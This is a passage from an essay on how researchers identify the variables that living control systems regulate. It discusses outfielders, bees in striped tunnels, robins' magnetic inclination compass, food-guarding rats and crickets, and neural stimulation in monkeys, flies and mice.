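Simulations haven't settled which variable fielders control. McLeod, Reed and Dienes found that a simulated fielder using their two rules took a path indistinguishable from those of real fielders. Marken (2001), in *More Mind Readings*, compared models controlling optical acceleration, the linear trajectory and optical velocity, and found that optical velocity fitted real fielders best. *Comparison of Baseball Catching Models*, a demonstration on his website, rejects the acceleration model as wrong because it misses many balls that the velocity model catches. Those misses could come from the choice of variable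 or from the way the program turns errors into running.

People may also use different variables for different parts of the task. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) concluded in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that people don't use optical acceleration cancellation to judge whether they can reach a ball. Ceyte, Casanova and Bootsma (2021) used a virtual driving task in *Reversals in Movement Direction in Locomotor Interception of Uniformly Moving Targets*, and argued that holding a single angle constant could not fully explain how people steer to intercept a target.

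### Changing gravity

A more recent experiment revived prediction as an explanation of how people catch balls. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) changed the strength of gravity, which is constant for real outfielders.

They proposed that a fielder estimates how long the ball will stay in the air and where it will come down, and keeps revising both estimates while running. At launch, a ball of known diameter b that covers an angle θ in the fielder's view must be about b/θ away. If its angle of elevation is rising at a rate α̇, its upward speed is α̇b/θ. A ball thrown upward at speed v returns to its starting height after a time 2v/g, so the flight time is

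T = 2bα̇/(gθ)

A fielder who has the wrong value for g will get the wrong flight time. The rules based on optical angles do not contain g, so Aguado and López-Moliner expected them to predict different paths when gravity changed.

Twelve people took part, and the analysis covered 11 of them. Each participant wore a headset and did 900 trials, chasing a virtual football launched from 40 metres away towards a point 3 metres from where they stood. Gravity was normal, 10% stronger or 10% weaker, and the ball was normal size, 10% larger or 10% smaller. The ball vanished after 90% of its flight. Participants continued to where they thought it would land and pressed a button when they thought it had returned to eye height. They got no feedback on how well they had done.

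Stronger gravity clearly made people's paths bulge more when the ball landed in front of them and less when it landed behind them. The model with two optical rules predicted a symmetrical pattern that did not appear in the data, even after Aguado and López-Moliner gave it extra adjustable settings. The predictive model reproduced the observed pattern. It also fitted the participants' running speeds slightly better, with an R² of 0.98 for both sideways and forward-and-back movement, compared with 0.94 and 0.96 for the two-rule model.

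The best-fitting model fielder used a value for g that weighted normal gravity at 19% and simulated gravity at 81%. When simulated gravity is 10% stronger than normal, this fielder overestimates the flight time by about 2%, or 0.06 seconds for a 3.5-second flight.

Aguado and López-Moliner found that, at normal gravity, their model was almost indistinguishable from the optical rules. That would explain how the earlier virtual reality study could favour optical acceleration even if people were predicting. It is also a clear case of rivals that do equally well until someone finds the right disturbance, here a change in gravity.

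The predictive fielder is still a control system, because it adjusts its running speed to match the predicted distance to the landing place divided by the predicted time left. But its input function now includes the ball's size and the strength of gravity. A tester who had listed only optical angles would have missed the controlled variable.

I think the question is still open. The button presses implied that participants relied more heavily on normal gravity than the 19% that best fitted their running. Aguado and López-Moliner attribute this to the ball having vanished by then. That is reasonable, but it means one setting doesn't explain both results. The model also missed an effect of gravity on sideways speed. Participants had no chance to learn from their mistakes, and they had to estimate the end of the flight without seeing it, which may encourage prediction. The experiment also didn't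 include Marken's optical velocity model, so it doesn't show whether that model would have done better than the optical rules it did include.

Another possibility is that the optical regularities are all by-products. The 2025 review *Computational elements of natural vision* raises the questions of why so many different rules fit people's catching and how people would decide when to switch between them. It describes a model in which the catcher chooses the best movements given uncertain information. According to Aguado and López-Moliner, such a simulated catcher reacts to the ball moment by moment in some conditions and predicts in others, depending on how uncertain its observations are and how long the ball is in the air. If people catch this way, a tester who found that a catcher kept optical velocity steady in one condition would find that the catcher did not do so in another.

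### When the surroundings are part of the variable

The linear trajectory is a path across a background, so Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the background moves. Eleven skilled catchers ran for balls in a gymnasium while three projectors covered the wall behind the thrower with drifting dots. The balls landed to the left or right, 4 or 8 metres away. The dots moved diagonally at 2 or 8 metres per second, in the same sideways direction as the ball or the opposite one. Each person made 32 attempts of about two seconds each.

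When the dots moved sideways with the ball, the fielders ran more forward at first and then to the side. When the dots moved against the ball, the fielders ran more to the side at first and then forward. The dots should have made little difference if fielders judged the ball's direction only in relation to themselves, so the scenery seems to be part of what they perceive when they track a ball. This fits the linear trajectory, but it doesn't exclude every rival, because a moving wall could also mislead people about their own movement.

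*Just Following Instructions*, the demonstration with the target disk, has a simpler form of the same kind of disturbance. The participant uses a mouse to keep the target about a quarter of an inch across. In the example on Marken's website, the participant controlled the target's size nearly three times as accurately when the six grey disks around it were a constant size as when they grew and shrank.

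That drop alone would be weak evidence, because changing disks might simply be distracting. The target also grew when the grey disks grew and shrank when they shrank, which is stronger evidence. Distraction would make the target's size more erratic, but there is no obvious reason for it to make the target follow the grey disks.

If the participant is controlling a relationship between the target and the grey disks, as Marken concludes, a tester could find out how strong it is. Suppose the participant keeps A − mB constant, where A is the size of the target, B is the size of the grey disks, and m is a fixed number. Whenever the grey disks grow by 1 millimetre, the target will grow by m millimetres. If m is zero, the participant is controlling the target's size as instructed. If m is small, "the target's size, slightly misperceived" would be as good a description as "a relationship".

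A tester who measured only the target would think that the participant had become worse at the task, when the participant might be controlling their own perception just as well as before. So the tester can't be sure from the instructions what the participant is controlling, even when the participant is trying to follow them.

Marken's tracking study relies on a similar inference, because people's performance also got worse when something other than the target changed. But the disks provide better evidence. Changing the grey disks changes the size at which the target settles, and a lower output gain would barely affect that size if control is good. In Marken's study, people still aimed for the same height when the target and cursor moved further apart, but they tracked it less closely, which a lower output gain would explain completely.

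## Testing animals that sense what humans cannot

The people who chased balls and followed cursors had eyes much like their testers', but other animals may sense the world quite differently. Jakob von Uexküll, a biologist who worked in Germany in the early twentieth century, held that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. His best-known example is the tick, which waits on a plant until a mammal passes. A person sees a deer's shape, colour and gait. The tick perceives only the smell of butyric acid from the deer's skin, which makes it let go of the plant, and then the deer's warmth and the feel of its hair and skin.

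If the test works only when the tester and the subject perceive alike, it should fail with animals that sense what humans cannot. Studies of bees, robins, rats and crickets give some evidence on whether it does. Only the rat and cricket researchers drew on Powers, and Bell (2013), in *Control in living systems*, uses the test by name when interpreting the cricket results. The bee and robin studies follow the same logic without naming the test.

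### Bees in a tunnel

*Honeybee Navigation En Route to the Goal* describes how a bee flying through a hole in a window tends to keep to the middle. Kirchner and Srinivasan (1989), in *Freely flying honeybees use image motion to estimate object distance*, found that bees balance the speeds at which the images of the two sides move across their eyes. An observer would naturally suppose that the bee is keeping equal distances on both sides, but its eyes are too close together for it to judge distance by comparing their views. Srinivasan, Lehrer and colleagues (1991), in *Range perception through apparent image speed in freely flying honeybees*, later tested the image-speed explanation against several rivals.

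Researchers trained bees to fly to sugar water through a tunnel 40 cm long and 12 cm wide, usually with vertical stripes on both walls. A motor could move the stripes on one wall. The bees flew closer to that wall when its stripes moved in their direction of flight, and farther from it when the stripes moved the opposite way. The wall itself stayed in place, so bees that were balancing their distances from the two walls should have stayed in the middle.

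The angular speed of a wall's image, directly to the bee's side, is the wall's speed relative to the bee divided by its distance. Let V be the bee's speed and W the speed at which the stripes move against its direction of flight. If a is the distance to the moving stripes and b the distance to the still ones, the two angular speeds are equal when

(V + W)/a = V/b

For a bee flying at 40 cm per second past stripes moving the opposite way at 20 cm per second, this becomes 60/a = 40/b. The bee should fly 7.2 cm from the moving stripes and 4.8 cm from the still ones. If the stripes move in the same direction as the bee, W is −20 and the distances are 4 cm and 8 cm.

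Srinivasan and colleagues did the same calculation for stripes moving at 38 cm per second. The flight paths fitted it quite well, especially when the bees and the stripes moved in opposite directions. In flights where both walls appeared to move backwards past the bee, the two angular speeds rarely differed by more than 50%. This control is loose compared with human tracking, but a bee flying at 40 cm per second is in the tunnel for only a second.

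| Rival variable | Disturbance | What a bee using it should do | What the bees did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to each wall | Stripes on one wall move | Stay in the middle | Moved towards or away from the moving stripes |
| How fast each pattern expands as the bee approaches it | One wall has horizontal stripes | Stay in the middle | Flew closer to the horizontal stripes |
| Number of stripes passing each eye per second | Stripes on one wall are up to four times as wide | Move towards the wider stripes | Stayed in the middle |

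Horizontal stripes look the same all the way along the tunnel, so a bee flying straight ahead gets no sense of movement from them, and the wall seems far away.

The bees could not have controlled the rate of passing stripes by moving sideways. If the walls are still, that rate is the bee's speed divided by the spacing of the stripes, whatever the distance to the wall. Moving towards the wider stripes would therefore not have changed the difference in rate between the two walls.

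Srinivasan and colleagues first settled on angular speed "by default", after eliminating the other candidates. The calculation for moving stripes gave them a more direct test. People can also see stripes move, so to find the bees' variable the researchers needed an unfamiliar rule for combining what both species can see, but not an unfamiliar sense.

### The robin's compass

People can't feel the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, and some scientists therefore doubted that birds could. *Myths in magnetosensation* quotes the ornithologist Fritz Braun, who wrote in 1898 that a sense essentially different from human senses was "for epistemological reasons unacceptable". According to *The discovery of the use of magnetic navigational information*, the first experimental evidence of a magnetic compass met similar doubts in the 1960s. Earlier researchers had also looked for a magnetic sense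 in birds and found none.

The evidence came from European robins, which migrate at night. Wiltschko and Wiltschko explain that caged migrants become restless in the migration season and prefer the side of the cage facing their migratory direction. When researchers use electric coils to turn magnetic north, the birds change their heading to keep the same magnetic bearing. *The Magnetic Compass of Birds* reports that more than 20 other species also have a magnetic compass.

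A magnetic bearing can come from either of two properties of the field. A compass needle responds to *polarity*, which distinguishes the north end of a field line from the south end. In the northern hemisphere, field lines also slope down into the ground towards the north, so a bird could find north from this *inclination* without detecting polarity.

Both methods give the same answer everywhere that robins normally live. In 1972, Wolfgang and Roswitha Wiltschko distinguished between the methods by reversing the horizontal and vertical parts of the magnetic field independently. The table gives the directions for spring, when robins normally head north.

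| Field | Needle points | Field lines slope down towards | Robins head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | North | North | North |
| Horizontal part reversed | South | South | South |
| Vertical part reversed | North | South | South |
| Both parts reversed | South | North | North |

The robins followed the slope of the field in every case. If h is the northward part of the field and v the downward part, a compass needle's direction depends on the sign of h, while the robins' direction depends on the sign of h × v. Reversing both parts therefore turns the needle around but doesn't change the robins' direction.

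The first disturbance, turning magnetic north with coils, could not have revealed this, because it turned the needle and the slope together. *Sensing Magnetic Directions in Birds* points out that an ordinary compass registers no difference when only the vertical part of the field is reversed. A tester who relied on one would have seen the robins turn round for no apparent reason, because the compass's input function differs from theirs.

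Where the field is horizontal, v is zero and h × v gives no direction. *Migratory blackcaps can use their magnetic compass at 5 degrees inclination* (Schwarze, Steenken and colleagues, 2016) reports that blackcaps could orient when the field sloped by 5° but headed in random directions when it was level. This is slightly surprising, because level field lines still run north and south. A bird that first found this line and then used the slope to choose an end should have headed north or south, not east or west. The sign of h × v therefore predicts which way the birds turn, but it doesn't fully describe their input function.

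A badly chosen disturbance could also have hidden the compass. The Wiltschkos' review *Magnetic orientation in birds* describes robins that had been living in a field of 46,000 nanotesla. The birds could not orient at 34,000 nanotesla and below, or at 60,000 and above. After at least three days in one of these fields, they could orient in it. A tester who changed the field strength and tested the birds the same night might have concluded that they had no magnetic sense.

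Not everyone accepts that robins use an inclination compass. In *Migrating European Robins did not make use of a magnetic inclination compass*, Rabøl (2022) found no sign of one in robins he tested on a Danish island, and complained that few researchers outside the Wiltschkos' group had tested the idea. But Engels, Hein and colleagues (2012), most of whom worked at the University of Oldenburg, found in *Night-Migratory Songbirds Possess a Magnetic Compass in Both Eyes* that their robins used the standard inclination compass. The evidence for it therefore doesn't come from just one laboratory, although Rabøl's result still needs an explanation.

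### Rats and crickets that guard their food

A rat with a piece of food swerves away when another rat tries to steal it. Earlier researchers thought that the defender calculated how far to turn from information such as the type of food and the identity of the robber. In 2011, Bell and Pellis proposed in *A cybernetic perspective on food protection in rats* that the defender instead controls its distance from the robber. *How is a cricket like a rat?* extended the idea to field crickets. The competing explanation for crickets was that their escape is *ballistic*, meaning that they can't adjust it once it has started.

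Bell describes both studies in her thesis. She tracked the animals frame by frame on video and treated the robber's movements as the disturbance. In the rats, the angle of the turn varied more (standard deviation 41% of the mean) than the distance between the animals' noses (31%). The next table gives her later analysis, which used the lengths of the animals' paths so that she could compare the two species.

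| | Rats | Crickets that turned away | Crickets that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 246 | 56 | 84 |
| Correlation of robber's path with defender's path | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Correlation of robber's path with distance | −0.08 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Correlation of defender's path with distance | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Standard deviation of defender's path, as a share of its mean | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
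| Standard deviation of final distance, as a share of its mean | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

(For a larger set of 281 cricket encounters, Bell gives the correlation between robber's path and distance as 0.18. This is probably a misprint for 0.018, which fits the p-value of 0.762 printed beside it.)

Bell says that the lack of correlation between the robber's path and distance, together with the low variation in distance, is the test for the controlled variable. But she didn't calculate what the correlation would have been without control, as Powers's third step requires. A rough estimate is possible for the crickets that ran. If both animals run in a straight line, the final gap is the starting gap plus the defender's run minus the robber's run. If the starting gap is also constant and the two runs are independent and equally variable, the correlation between the robber's run and the gap would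 be about −0.71, far from the observed −0.05.

The two runs might also match because the robber was following the defender. If the robber were matching the defender with some random error, the gap would be unrelated to the defender's run and negatively correlated with the robber's. If the defender were matching the robber instead, the gap would be unrelated to the robber's run and positively correlated with the defender's. The table has the second pattern. The correlation between the defender's path and the distance puzzled Bell because it did not seem to fit the theory, but imperfect control by the defender would produce it.

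These results are strong evidence against a fixed, ballistic escape in crickets, but weaker evidence that the controlled variable is distance. A cricket that ran at about the robber's speed for as long as it was chased would also have a fairly constant gap. However, the defenders kept moving away after the robber had stopped, which favours distance. A tester could check this with a mechanical robber that sometimes stopped 1 cm away and sometimes 5 cm away. A cricket controlling distance would move farther when the robber stopped 1 cm away.

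Bell filmed the crickets in infrared light because the trials took place in the dark, so the defenders must have detected the robber by something other than sight, perhaps touch, smell, vibration or moving air. Any of these could be the controlled variable, since they all generally weaken with distance. Bell measured the distance between the two heads on the video, which is the version of that variable that a human can see.

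### Which link in the chain does the animal control?

Many of the variables an animal might be controlling are links in one causal chain. In the tunnel, a bee's distance from a wall affects the speed of the wall's image, which affects a signal in the bee. Moving the stripes changed the image speed without changing the distance. The bees then flew closer to one wall than the other to make the image speeds equal again, so they can't have been controlling the distances.

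The bees could still have been controlling a perception derived from image speed, such as distance. Suppose a bee estimates its distance to each wall by dividing its own speed by the wall's angular speed, which gives the right answer if the wall is still. The two estimates are equal exactly when the two angular speeds are equal, so this bee would settle on the same path as a bee that compared the angular speeds directly. Srinivasan and colleagues say that their experiments don't show whether bees turn image speed into a perception of distance.

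Bees also seem to rely on image motion when they tell other bees how far away food is. *Distance estimation by foraging honeybees* describes bees that flew from a hive on a 50-metre building to a feeder on the roof of a 34-metre one. They signalled a much shorter distance than they had flown. The ground's image moves more slowly past a bee high above it, which would explain the mistake.

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar causal chain in the frog. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving objects, including pellets thrown past it, so its visual signal might represent flies, food, or small dark moving things. In a pond where every small dark moving thing is a fly, the frog would behave the same way whichever of these the signal represented. A pellet produces the nearer cause, a moving speck in the frog's view, without the more distant one, a fly, and the frog still responds to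 the speck.

Ruth Millikan nevertheless holds that the signal is about food, because the mechanism evolved because it helped frogs get food, while Karen Neander holds that the signal is about the small, dark, moving thing. Both would expect the frog to snap at the pellet, so no disturbance of the frog's surroundings can show which of them is right.

The frog's snap may not control anything. Bell says the founders of cybernetics suggested that a frog strikes too quickly for feedback to correct the movement, although she adds that a frog that misses will surely try again. A tester would do better to look for a slower variable, such as how full the frog's stomach is. The tester could put food directly into the stomach and see whether the frog snapped less. If inert pellets of the same volume had the same effect, the frog would probably be controlling fullness rather than nourishment.

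In his 1986 essay *Misrepresentation*, the philosopher Fred Dretske discussed even simpler organisms, bacteria with tiny internal magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, these bacteria swim towards magnetic north. The field slopes downward in that direction, so they move away from surface water, which has too much oxygen for them. A bar magnet held the wrong way round sends them up into the surface water. Dretske asked whether the internal magnets indicate the direction of the field or the direction of oxygen-free water.

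One of these bacteria swings back if a tester pushes it out of line, so its alignment might pass the first six steps of the test. But the magnets are fixed inside the cell, and the field turns the whole cell as it would turn a compass needle. Dead bacteria line up too. The cell doesn't compare a signal with a reference value, and it uses none of its own energy to turn. Its alignment is stable without being controlled, like the position of an object on a spring, so asking which link in the chain the alignment controls makes no sense.

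Biologists have found that some magnetic bacteria swim along magnetic field lines and reverse direction when they sense too much or too little oxygen, so they gather where the concentration suits them. If a tester raised the oxygen level and the bacteria moved until they reached the old concentration again, that would be evidence that they were controlling oxygen, or some chemical effect of it inside the cell. The magnetic field would then be part of how their swimming changes the oxygen around them.

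### How a tester comes to propose the right variable

The robin experiments answer Braun's objection. The experimenters could not feel a magnetic field, and the birds turned out to use it differently from a man-made compass. The Wiltschkos could still identify the variable because physicists had already worked out how to describe and measure a field's inclination.

A tester also has to choose disturbances that the animal can detect. Moore (2025), in *What Needs to be Known*, points out that the smallest noticeable difference is much harder to measure in an animal than in a person. An animal that does not respond to a disturbance may not be controlling the variable, or it may not have noticed the change.

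Bell suggests two approaches when nobody knows what an animal is controlling. The first is to track its movements with software, calculate every possible quantity and see which ones stay most stable. She warns that this would be laborious and might still miss the quantity the animal controls. The second is to record the movements in Eshkol-Wachman notation, which uses symbols to show how each body part moves relative to the rest of the body, another animal and the surroundings. Researchers who did this for fighting male sage-grouse noticed that the birds stay shoulder to shoulder while they move forwards, backwards, sideways and in circles.

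Neither method can go beyond what the researcher has recorded. A video of a robin in a cage contains no measurement of the magnetic field, so even a complete search of the video would not reveal the field's inclination.

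## What blocking sensors and recording nerves add

The researchers who studied bees, robins and crickets inferred what an animal was controlling from how it moved. Powers thought a tester needed more than that. Using a statue as his example, he warned in his September 1979 article that even after something has cancelled every push a tester makes, she can't be sure what kind of control system she has found until she discovers "the variable it is really sensing."

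### The statue that pushes back

A tester pushes a life-sized statue east, and it hardly tilts. She notices that the base tilts west just enough to offset the push. Wires run from the motors under the base to a black box a few yards away, which may be the control system.

The tester can see the statue's tilt, so she looks for a device that could see it too. She finds a photocell on a stand and covers it, but the statue still resists. After a careful search she finds four strain gauges in the base, which together register the centre of thrust, the point where the statue's load bears down. She disconnects them, and the next push tilts the statue. (An angry groundskeeper then arrests her, and Powers remarks that she may have discovered another control system.)

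Powers had assumed that the variable was the statue's orientation, which he could see, and he blamed this mistake on his own "human prejudices."

He did not say how controlling tilt would differ from controlling the centre of thrust. Suppose the statue is fixed to its base, weighs 200 kg and has its centre of gravity 1 metre up. The tester hangs a 5 kg bag from its outstretched hand, 60 cm to one side. A system controlling tilt would keep the statue upright, while one controlling the centre of thrust would lean it a little less than 1° away from the bag, as a person leans away from a heavy suitcase they are carrying.

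A tester who only pushed the statue and measured its tilt roughly could therefore complete all nine steps and wrongly accept tilt as the controlled variable. Blocking the sensor doesn't expose the mistake, because disconnecting the gauges also ends the resistance to tilting. She has to work out what the gauges respond to, then find a disturbance that affects that quantity differently from tilt.

### What a blocked sensor leaves open

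If control stops when the tester blocks a sensor and returns when she unblocks it, the sensor is very probably part of the loop. This rules out springs and props. It can also correct the tester's idea of the variable. In the game with three cursors, Powers told his readers to cover each cursor in turn, and the pattern of failures depends on what the subject is controlling:

| What the subject controls | C1 covered | C2 covered | C3 covered |
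|---|---|---|---|
| Position of C1 | Control fails | Control continues | Control continues |
| C1 level with C2 | Control fails | Control fails | Control continues |
| All three in a straight line | Control fails | Control fails | Control fails |

A tester who had considered only single cursors would learn that the subject was using two. But she would get the same result from a subject who kept C1 twice as far from the centre of the screen as C2. She would know which cursors enter the input function, but not how it combines them.

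The statue's gauges leave the same gap. The black box might subtract the west gauge's reading from the east gauge's, or it might then divide that difference by the total load to get the position of the centre of thrust. If the reference value is zero, both signals reach it in the same position. If the system keeps the centre of thrust 2 cm to the east, the tester can tell the signals apart by placing a 50 kg weight directly above that point. The difference between the gauges rises by a quarter, but the centre of thrust does not move.

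Powers's eighth step rejects a sensor if control survives without it, but this is unjustified if the subject has another sensor that can do the same job. Fruit flies have a group of neurons that act as a compass. A patch of activity moves round a ring in the brain as the fly turns. According to *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity*, both landmarks and the fly's own movements update this patch, and in darkness only the fly's movements do. If a fly held its course after the lights went out, the tester could not conclude that its eyes had played no part while the lights were on. She would have to block the two sources separately and then together.

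Control can also fail for reasons that have little to do with sensing. A human subject whose cursor disappears behind cardboard, for example, may give up. *Evolutionarily conserved brainstem architecture enables gravity-guided vertical navigation* describes young zebrafish that change depth in the dark through a series of swims in a consistent direction. They veered off course if they lost the part of the ear that senses gravity, the neurons that receive its signals, or the neurons that project to the spinal cord. A tester who knew only that an operation had ruined the steering could not tell which part of the loop it had damaged.

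A blocked sensor doesn't always stop sending a signal, either. When the tester insulates the sensor in the winter room, it stays close to its last temperature for a while. If that temperature is slightly below the reference value, and the error sets how fast the heating increases, the radiator will keep getting hotter. The tester has replaced a true signal with a false one, and she can learn more by falsifying the signal deliberately and by a known amount.

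### Changing the signal but not the world

Suppose the tester can add an amount s to the subject's perceptual signal without touching the variable outside:

p = q + s

A subject that keeps the perceived variable p at 10 will hold the outside variable q at 10 when s is 0 and at 8 when s is 2. With a loop gain of 99, the values differ slightly from these round numbers. The next table also includes an ordinary disturbance and a change of goal.

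| What changes | Outside variable q | Signal p | Output o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.90 | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| A disturbance adds 2 to q | 9.92 | 9.92 | 7.92 |
| The tester adds 2 to the signal | 7.92 | 9.92 | 7.92 |
| The subject lowers its reference value to 8 | 7.92 | 7.92 | 7.92 |

The subject acts the same way whether the tester disturbs the variable q or adds to the perceptual signal p, because the control loop responds only to p. The tester can tell these apart by measuring q. But if she sees only q and the output, she can't tell a false perception from a change of goal.

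If she knows the size of s and the subject's goal hasn't changed, she can predict that q will move by almost exactly s in the opposite direction. The candle beside the thermostat was a crude version of this, because it warmed the sensor and left the rest of the room cold.

Powers's version for human subjects placed a slowly oscillating prism between the screen and the subject's eyes. If the subject was trying to make a cursor move in a regular pattern, the cursor on the screen would no longer follow that pattern. "The subject controls the visual image, not the reality," he wrote. When the prism shifts the image 2 cm to the right, a subject trying to keep the cursor straight ahead should move it 2 cm to the left.

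Whether that happens depends on what the subject is controlling. In the same article, Powers's imaginary subject keeps a cursor on a plus sign in the middle of the screen. A prism in front of the whole display would shift both together, so they would still look aligned and he would leave the cursor where it was. Someone keeping the cursor in a fixed direction relative to their own body would move it. The prism can therefore distinguish two goals that pushing the cursor could not, because both subjects would return a pushed cursor to the same place.

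Three months earlier, Powers had written that a driver's visual image of the road cannot be separated from the position of the car. He was objecting to psychologists who treat the image as a stimulus and the position as a response, when both belong to one physical situation. He was right about an ordinary road, but a tester could use a prism like his to separate an image from the thing it depicts.

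Using a prism is still a behavioural test, because the tester changes the light that reaches the subject's eyes and watches their hand. If the tester takes the image on the retina as the candidate variable, the prism is a disturbance that the subject opposes. Researchers did much the same thing when they moved the stripes in the bees' tunnel. But Powers added that many controlled variables could not be found even on the retina, because the subject computes them from the image. The tester would have to intervene in the nervous system to add a known amount to one of those variables.

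### Stimulating neurons in monkeys

Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues (1992), in *Microstimulation in visual area MT*, trained rhesus monkeys to judge the direction of barely detectable motion on a display. They then applied small electric currents to neurons in MT, an area of the visual cortex where nearby neurons tend to respond to the same direction of motion. The stimulation made the monkeys more likely to choose the direction those neurons preferred. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) had concluded that chemical damage to MT impaired these judgements and that its neurons were sensitive enough to account for them.

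This is good evidence that MT contributes to a monkey's judgement of motion, but it isn't evidence of continuous control. The monkey's answer doesn't change the motion on the screen, so the monkey can't cancel the current's effect. The current corresponds to s, but there is no q for the monkey to adjust.

An experimenter could close the loop by giving the monkey a joystick that moves the pattern and rewarding it for keeping the pattern still. Stimulating neurons that respond most strongly to upward motion should then make the monkey move the pattern steadily downward.

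A biased answer can also come from a change in how the animal chooses, without any change in what it sees. In *A Distinct Circuit for Biasing Visual Perceptual Decisions*, Cover, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had mice report changes in a visual display and stimulated neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions. The stimulation strongly biased the mice's decisions, but the size of the bias depended partly on the reward they expected. It probably would not have if the stimulation had simply added a fixed amount to a visual signal.

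### A false turn in the fly's compass

Fruit flies match the equation p = q + s much more closely. Green, Vijayan and colleagues (2019), in *A neural heading estimate is compared with an internal goal*, studied how a fly uses its compass neurons to guide its turns. Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, genetically modified neurons that normally carry information about how fast the fly is turning, so that they would respond to a chemical. When the researchers puffed the chemical onto these neurons as the fly walked on a ball, the patch of activity in its compass jumped to a new position, as it would have if the fly had turned.

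The fly then typically made a real turn in the direction that would bring the patch back by the shortest route. In the 40% of trials where the patch returned to its starting position, the fly had turned away from its original course to correct an error that existed only in its brain.

Forty per cent is low compared with people tracking a cursor, and the analysis covered only four flies. The patch also moves spontaneously, so some of the returns may have happened by chance. But over 53 trials, the flies tended to turn right after the patch jumped clockwise and left after it jumped anticlockwise, which chance doesn't easily explain.

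The puff probably did not give the fly a new goal, because the recording shows that the patch jumped before the fly turned and then went back. If the goal had changed, the patch should have stayed where it was until the fly began to turn, then settled somewhere else. An observer who saw only the fly's legs might reasonably have concluded that the fly had a new goal.

In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (2024), Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues identified neurons that seem to carry the goal. Their flies walked on a ball, facing a screen with a bright bar that moved as they turned, like a distant landmark. Flies in this situation often keep the bar at a constant but apparently arbitrary angle. The experimenters shifted the bar by 90°, held it there for two seconds, and then returned control to the fly. When the fly corrected its course, activity in the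 compass had rotated by about 90° with the bar, but activity in another group, the FC2 neurons, had on average stayed in place. The compass therefore behaved like a perceptual signal and the FC2 neurons like a reference value.

They then used a laser to activate the FC2 neurons at one of two places about half the structure's width apart. If position in the structure represents direction, the flies should have headed in directions about 180° apart. The average difference was 166°. Flies without the light-sensitive protein did not reliably switch headings in this way.

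Other neurons carry out the later stages of the loop. In Mussells Pires and colleagues' model, cells called PFL3 neurons compare the heading with the goal and produce a signal to turn left or right. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues also found that these cells connect the compass to the steering system (*Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, 2024). Rayshubskiy and colleagues recorded a neuron further down the chain that often fired just before the corrective turn. So in one insect, researchers have candidates for the signal, the reference value, the comparison and the output.

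### Mice that follow a moving spout

Henry Yin's laboratory at Duke University has looked for similar signals in mice. Kim, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A striatal interneuron circuit for continuous target pursuit*, trained mice to follow a spout of sugar water that moved from side to side, and tracked each mouse's head and the spout 100 times a second. They classified 91 neurons as fast-spiking interneurons, which inhibit their neighbours in the striatum. In 56% of these, the firing rate varied with the distance between mouse and spout. Some fired faster when the spout was further to the left, and others when it was further to the right.

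When the researchers silenced these interneurons, the mice spent less time following the spout and, with the reversible method, stayed farther from it. Their overall speed of movement didn't change, so they had not become too weak or clumsy to run. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the manipulation may have interfered with the perception of distance, which is the most interesting possibility for someone looking for a controlled perception.

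They also stimulated the interneurons, which made the mice slower and increased their distance from the spout. Inhibiting the interneurons had the opposite effects. This shows that the cells matter for pursuit, but stimulating them this way isn't the same as adding s to a perceptual signal. The experimenters stimulated both sides of the brain without separating the "left" cells from the "right" ones. If the mouse uses the difference between the two groups, adding the same amount to both leaves that difference unchanged. The results look more like a change in how vigorously the mouse corrected its errors. A better test would excite only the "left" cells. The spout should then seem farther left than it is, and the mouse should settle to the left of it.

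The experiment also can't distinguish the perceptual signal from the error. The mouse's goal was always to have the spout directly in front, so the reference value for sideways distance was zero. The error was therefore the perception with its sign reversed, and any neuron that followed one also followed the other. To separate them, an experimenter could reward mice for keeping the spout 10 mm to their left. When a mouse succeeded, neurons carrying the perception should fire as they do whenever the spout is 10 mm to the left, and neurons carrying the error should fire as they do when the error is zero.

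### What the signal represents

Covering a cursor, turning out the lights and using a prism are behavioural tests, because the experimenter changes only what reaches the subject's senses and uses its actions as the evidence. Silencing or stimulating a neuron is a mixed case, because the evidence is still what the subject does, but the experimenter has changed the subject itself. Recording from a neuron isn't a behavioural test, because the evidence is the neuron's activity.

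Changing a subject's internal signals can reveal differences that no outside disturbance could. In the earlier example, two subjects were behaviourally equivalent even though one's internal signals were always twice as large as the other's. Adding 2 units to the smaller signal would move the outside variable by about 2, but adding 2 units to the larger one would move it by only about 1. To detect the difference this way, the experimenter would have to know that she had added the same amount to both signals.

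Recording can also test a proposed input function. *A cerebellar internal model calibrates a feedback controller involved in sensorimotor control* starts from a model in which young zebrafish add up the motion of the scenery over time as they swim. The researchers imaged neurons throughout the brain while the fish responded to moving scenery, and found evidence that the fish do this. Covering the fish's eyes alone could not have revealed this rule.

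With these methods, the experimenter no longer has to assume that she perceives the world as the animal does, though they don't verify whether she does. She must instead assume that the activity she has recorded represents what she thinks it represents.

In the fly, the evidence for that assumption is good. The activity follows the animal's heading, and the fly acts to correct a false change in it. The activity also continues to follow turns in the dark, so it can't simply represent the position of the bar. Still, interpreting the activity depends largely on the fly's behaviour. Mussells Pires and colleagues took the goal to be the fly's average heading while it walked steadily. To compare the two groups of neurons, they used trials in which the fly clearly returned to its old heading, because its goal had presumably stayed the same.

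The raw signal alone doesn't show which way a fly is facing, because when the bar is straight ahead, the patch may be at the top of the ring in one fly and at the bottom in another. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* explains that each fly learns the relationship between patch position and direction from experience, and that this relationship can change. An experimenter therefore has to compare each fly's neural activity with directions she has measured herself. In its definition of a compass, *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* requires each neuron's activity to correspond consistently to one direction in the surroundings for as long as the behaviour lasts.

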